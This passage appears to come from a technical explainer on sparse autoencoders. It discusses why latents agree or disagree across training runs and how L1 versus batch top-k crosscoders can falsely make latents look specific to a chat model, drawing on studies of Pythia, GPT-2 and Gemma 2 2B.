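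### Disagreement without mixing

The table shows why agreement between runs and correct latents can come apart.

| | Single-feature latents | Other latents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs agree | Both learn "red" | Both learn a latent for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S" |
| Runs disagree | One learns "red" and the other "blue", because neither has room for both | Each run tilts a latent by a different angle |

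Two runs can learn different latents that are all correct if the network has more features than the dictionary can hold. This should affect rare features most, since leaving out any one of them raises the autoencoder's loss only slightly. In the top-k runs on Pythia, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Rare latents may also be harder to learn accurately, which could explain some of this difference.

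A dictionary that is too wide causes a different problem. When Song and colleagues gave top-k autoencoders 160 latents for 80 planted features, the 80 best-matched latents had a similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the similarity between runs across all 160 latents was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to several latents matching the same feature about equally well. But the two figures cover different sets of latents. If the best 80 agreed at 0.95 between runs, agreement of only 0.59 among the other 80 would bring the average to 0.77. Agreement between runs can therefore be low even when a dictionary contains nearly all the correct latents, though the remaining latents may still be mixed.

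Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a latent is correct. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained two top-k autoencoders on synthetic data with 512 features. Latents that were more similar across the two runs tended to be more similar to a true feature (correlation 0.63). But both runs also learned a small group of nearly identical latents that matched no true feature, and most of these latents rarely fired.

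L1's greater stability across runs calls for the same caution. If the penalty favours a particular absorbing or composed latent, every run will tend to learn it, and it will match perfectly across runs even though it does not stand for a single feature.

Even unstable latents may reflect something real in the network. For instance, dense latents can change from run to run while the subspace they span stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports this kind of pattern. It also found that a large set of latents was stable across seeds for a trained GPT-2, but very few were for a randomised one. Explanation scores often fail to distinguish trained from randomised networks, so repeatability is a useful check on whether latents depend on what the network learned, though it can't identify single features.

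### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on two models. Each latent has one activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to study what changes when a base model, trained to continue text, is trained further to become a chat model. If a latent's decoder direction for the base model has near-zero length, the latent appears to represent something only the chat model has.

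Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested whether this appearance is reliable. They trained an L1 and a batch top-k crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of 100. The L1 penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

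This penalty can hide the fact that a concept is shared in two ways. One is an extreme form of shrinkage: if a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can reduce its base direction to zero. The other, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, replaces a shared latent with two separate ones. Suppose a concept has a direction of length one in each model and fires at 1. A shared latent has a penalty of 2λ, and a base-only latent and a chat-only latent have a penalty of λ each. Because the totals are equal, the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Batch top-k does, because the shared latent takes one place among the active latents and the pair takes two.

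To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues scaled each apparently chat-only latent to fit each model's activations as closely as possible, and calculated

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

where β is the best scale for each model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models represent it about equally. They calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, which reveals decoupling, and for its error, which reveals shrinkage.

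Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed these tests. The batch top-k crosscoder had fewer apparently chat-only latents, but most of them passed. Among the 3,176 batch top-k latents that looked most chat-specific, more passed at every threshold than among the L1 latents. The researchers also found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with nearly the same direction in the L1 crosscoder, but none in a comparable search of the batch top-k crosscoder. In about 60% of the L1 pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts, so the two models may sometimes use the same concept in different contexts.

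The false chat-only latents were also harder to explain. L1 latents that did badly on the two ratios had clearly lower explanation scores, while those that did well scored about the same as batch top-k latents. At least in this setting, L1 training seems to produce some good latents and many misleading ones.

Minder and colleagues then added chat-only latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. Near the start of a response, the half of the batch top-k latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest, but when ranked by the two ratios, the best half did almost as well as in batch top-k. Using all latents, both crosscoders closed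 78% of the gap, so L1 had captured about as much of the difference between the models, but the lengths of its decoder directions were a poor guide to which latents captured it.

These problems come partly from the crosscoder's penalty, which adds the lengths of the two directions. An ordinary L1 autoencoder trained on both models' concatenated activations would penalise the length of the concatenated direction instead. The penalty would be √2λ for the shared latent and 2λ for the separate pair, so L1 would favour the shared latent. The crosscoder result is therefore weak evidence that L1 duplicates latents in ordinary autoencoders.

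Batch top-k has its own bias, which favors shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so it can displace one that lowers the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. The new crosscoder had more latents that appeared to be chat-only, but it also had more decoupling and did not find more latents that were truly specific to the chat model.
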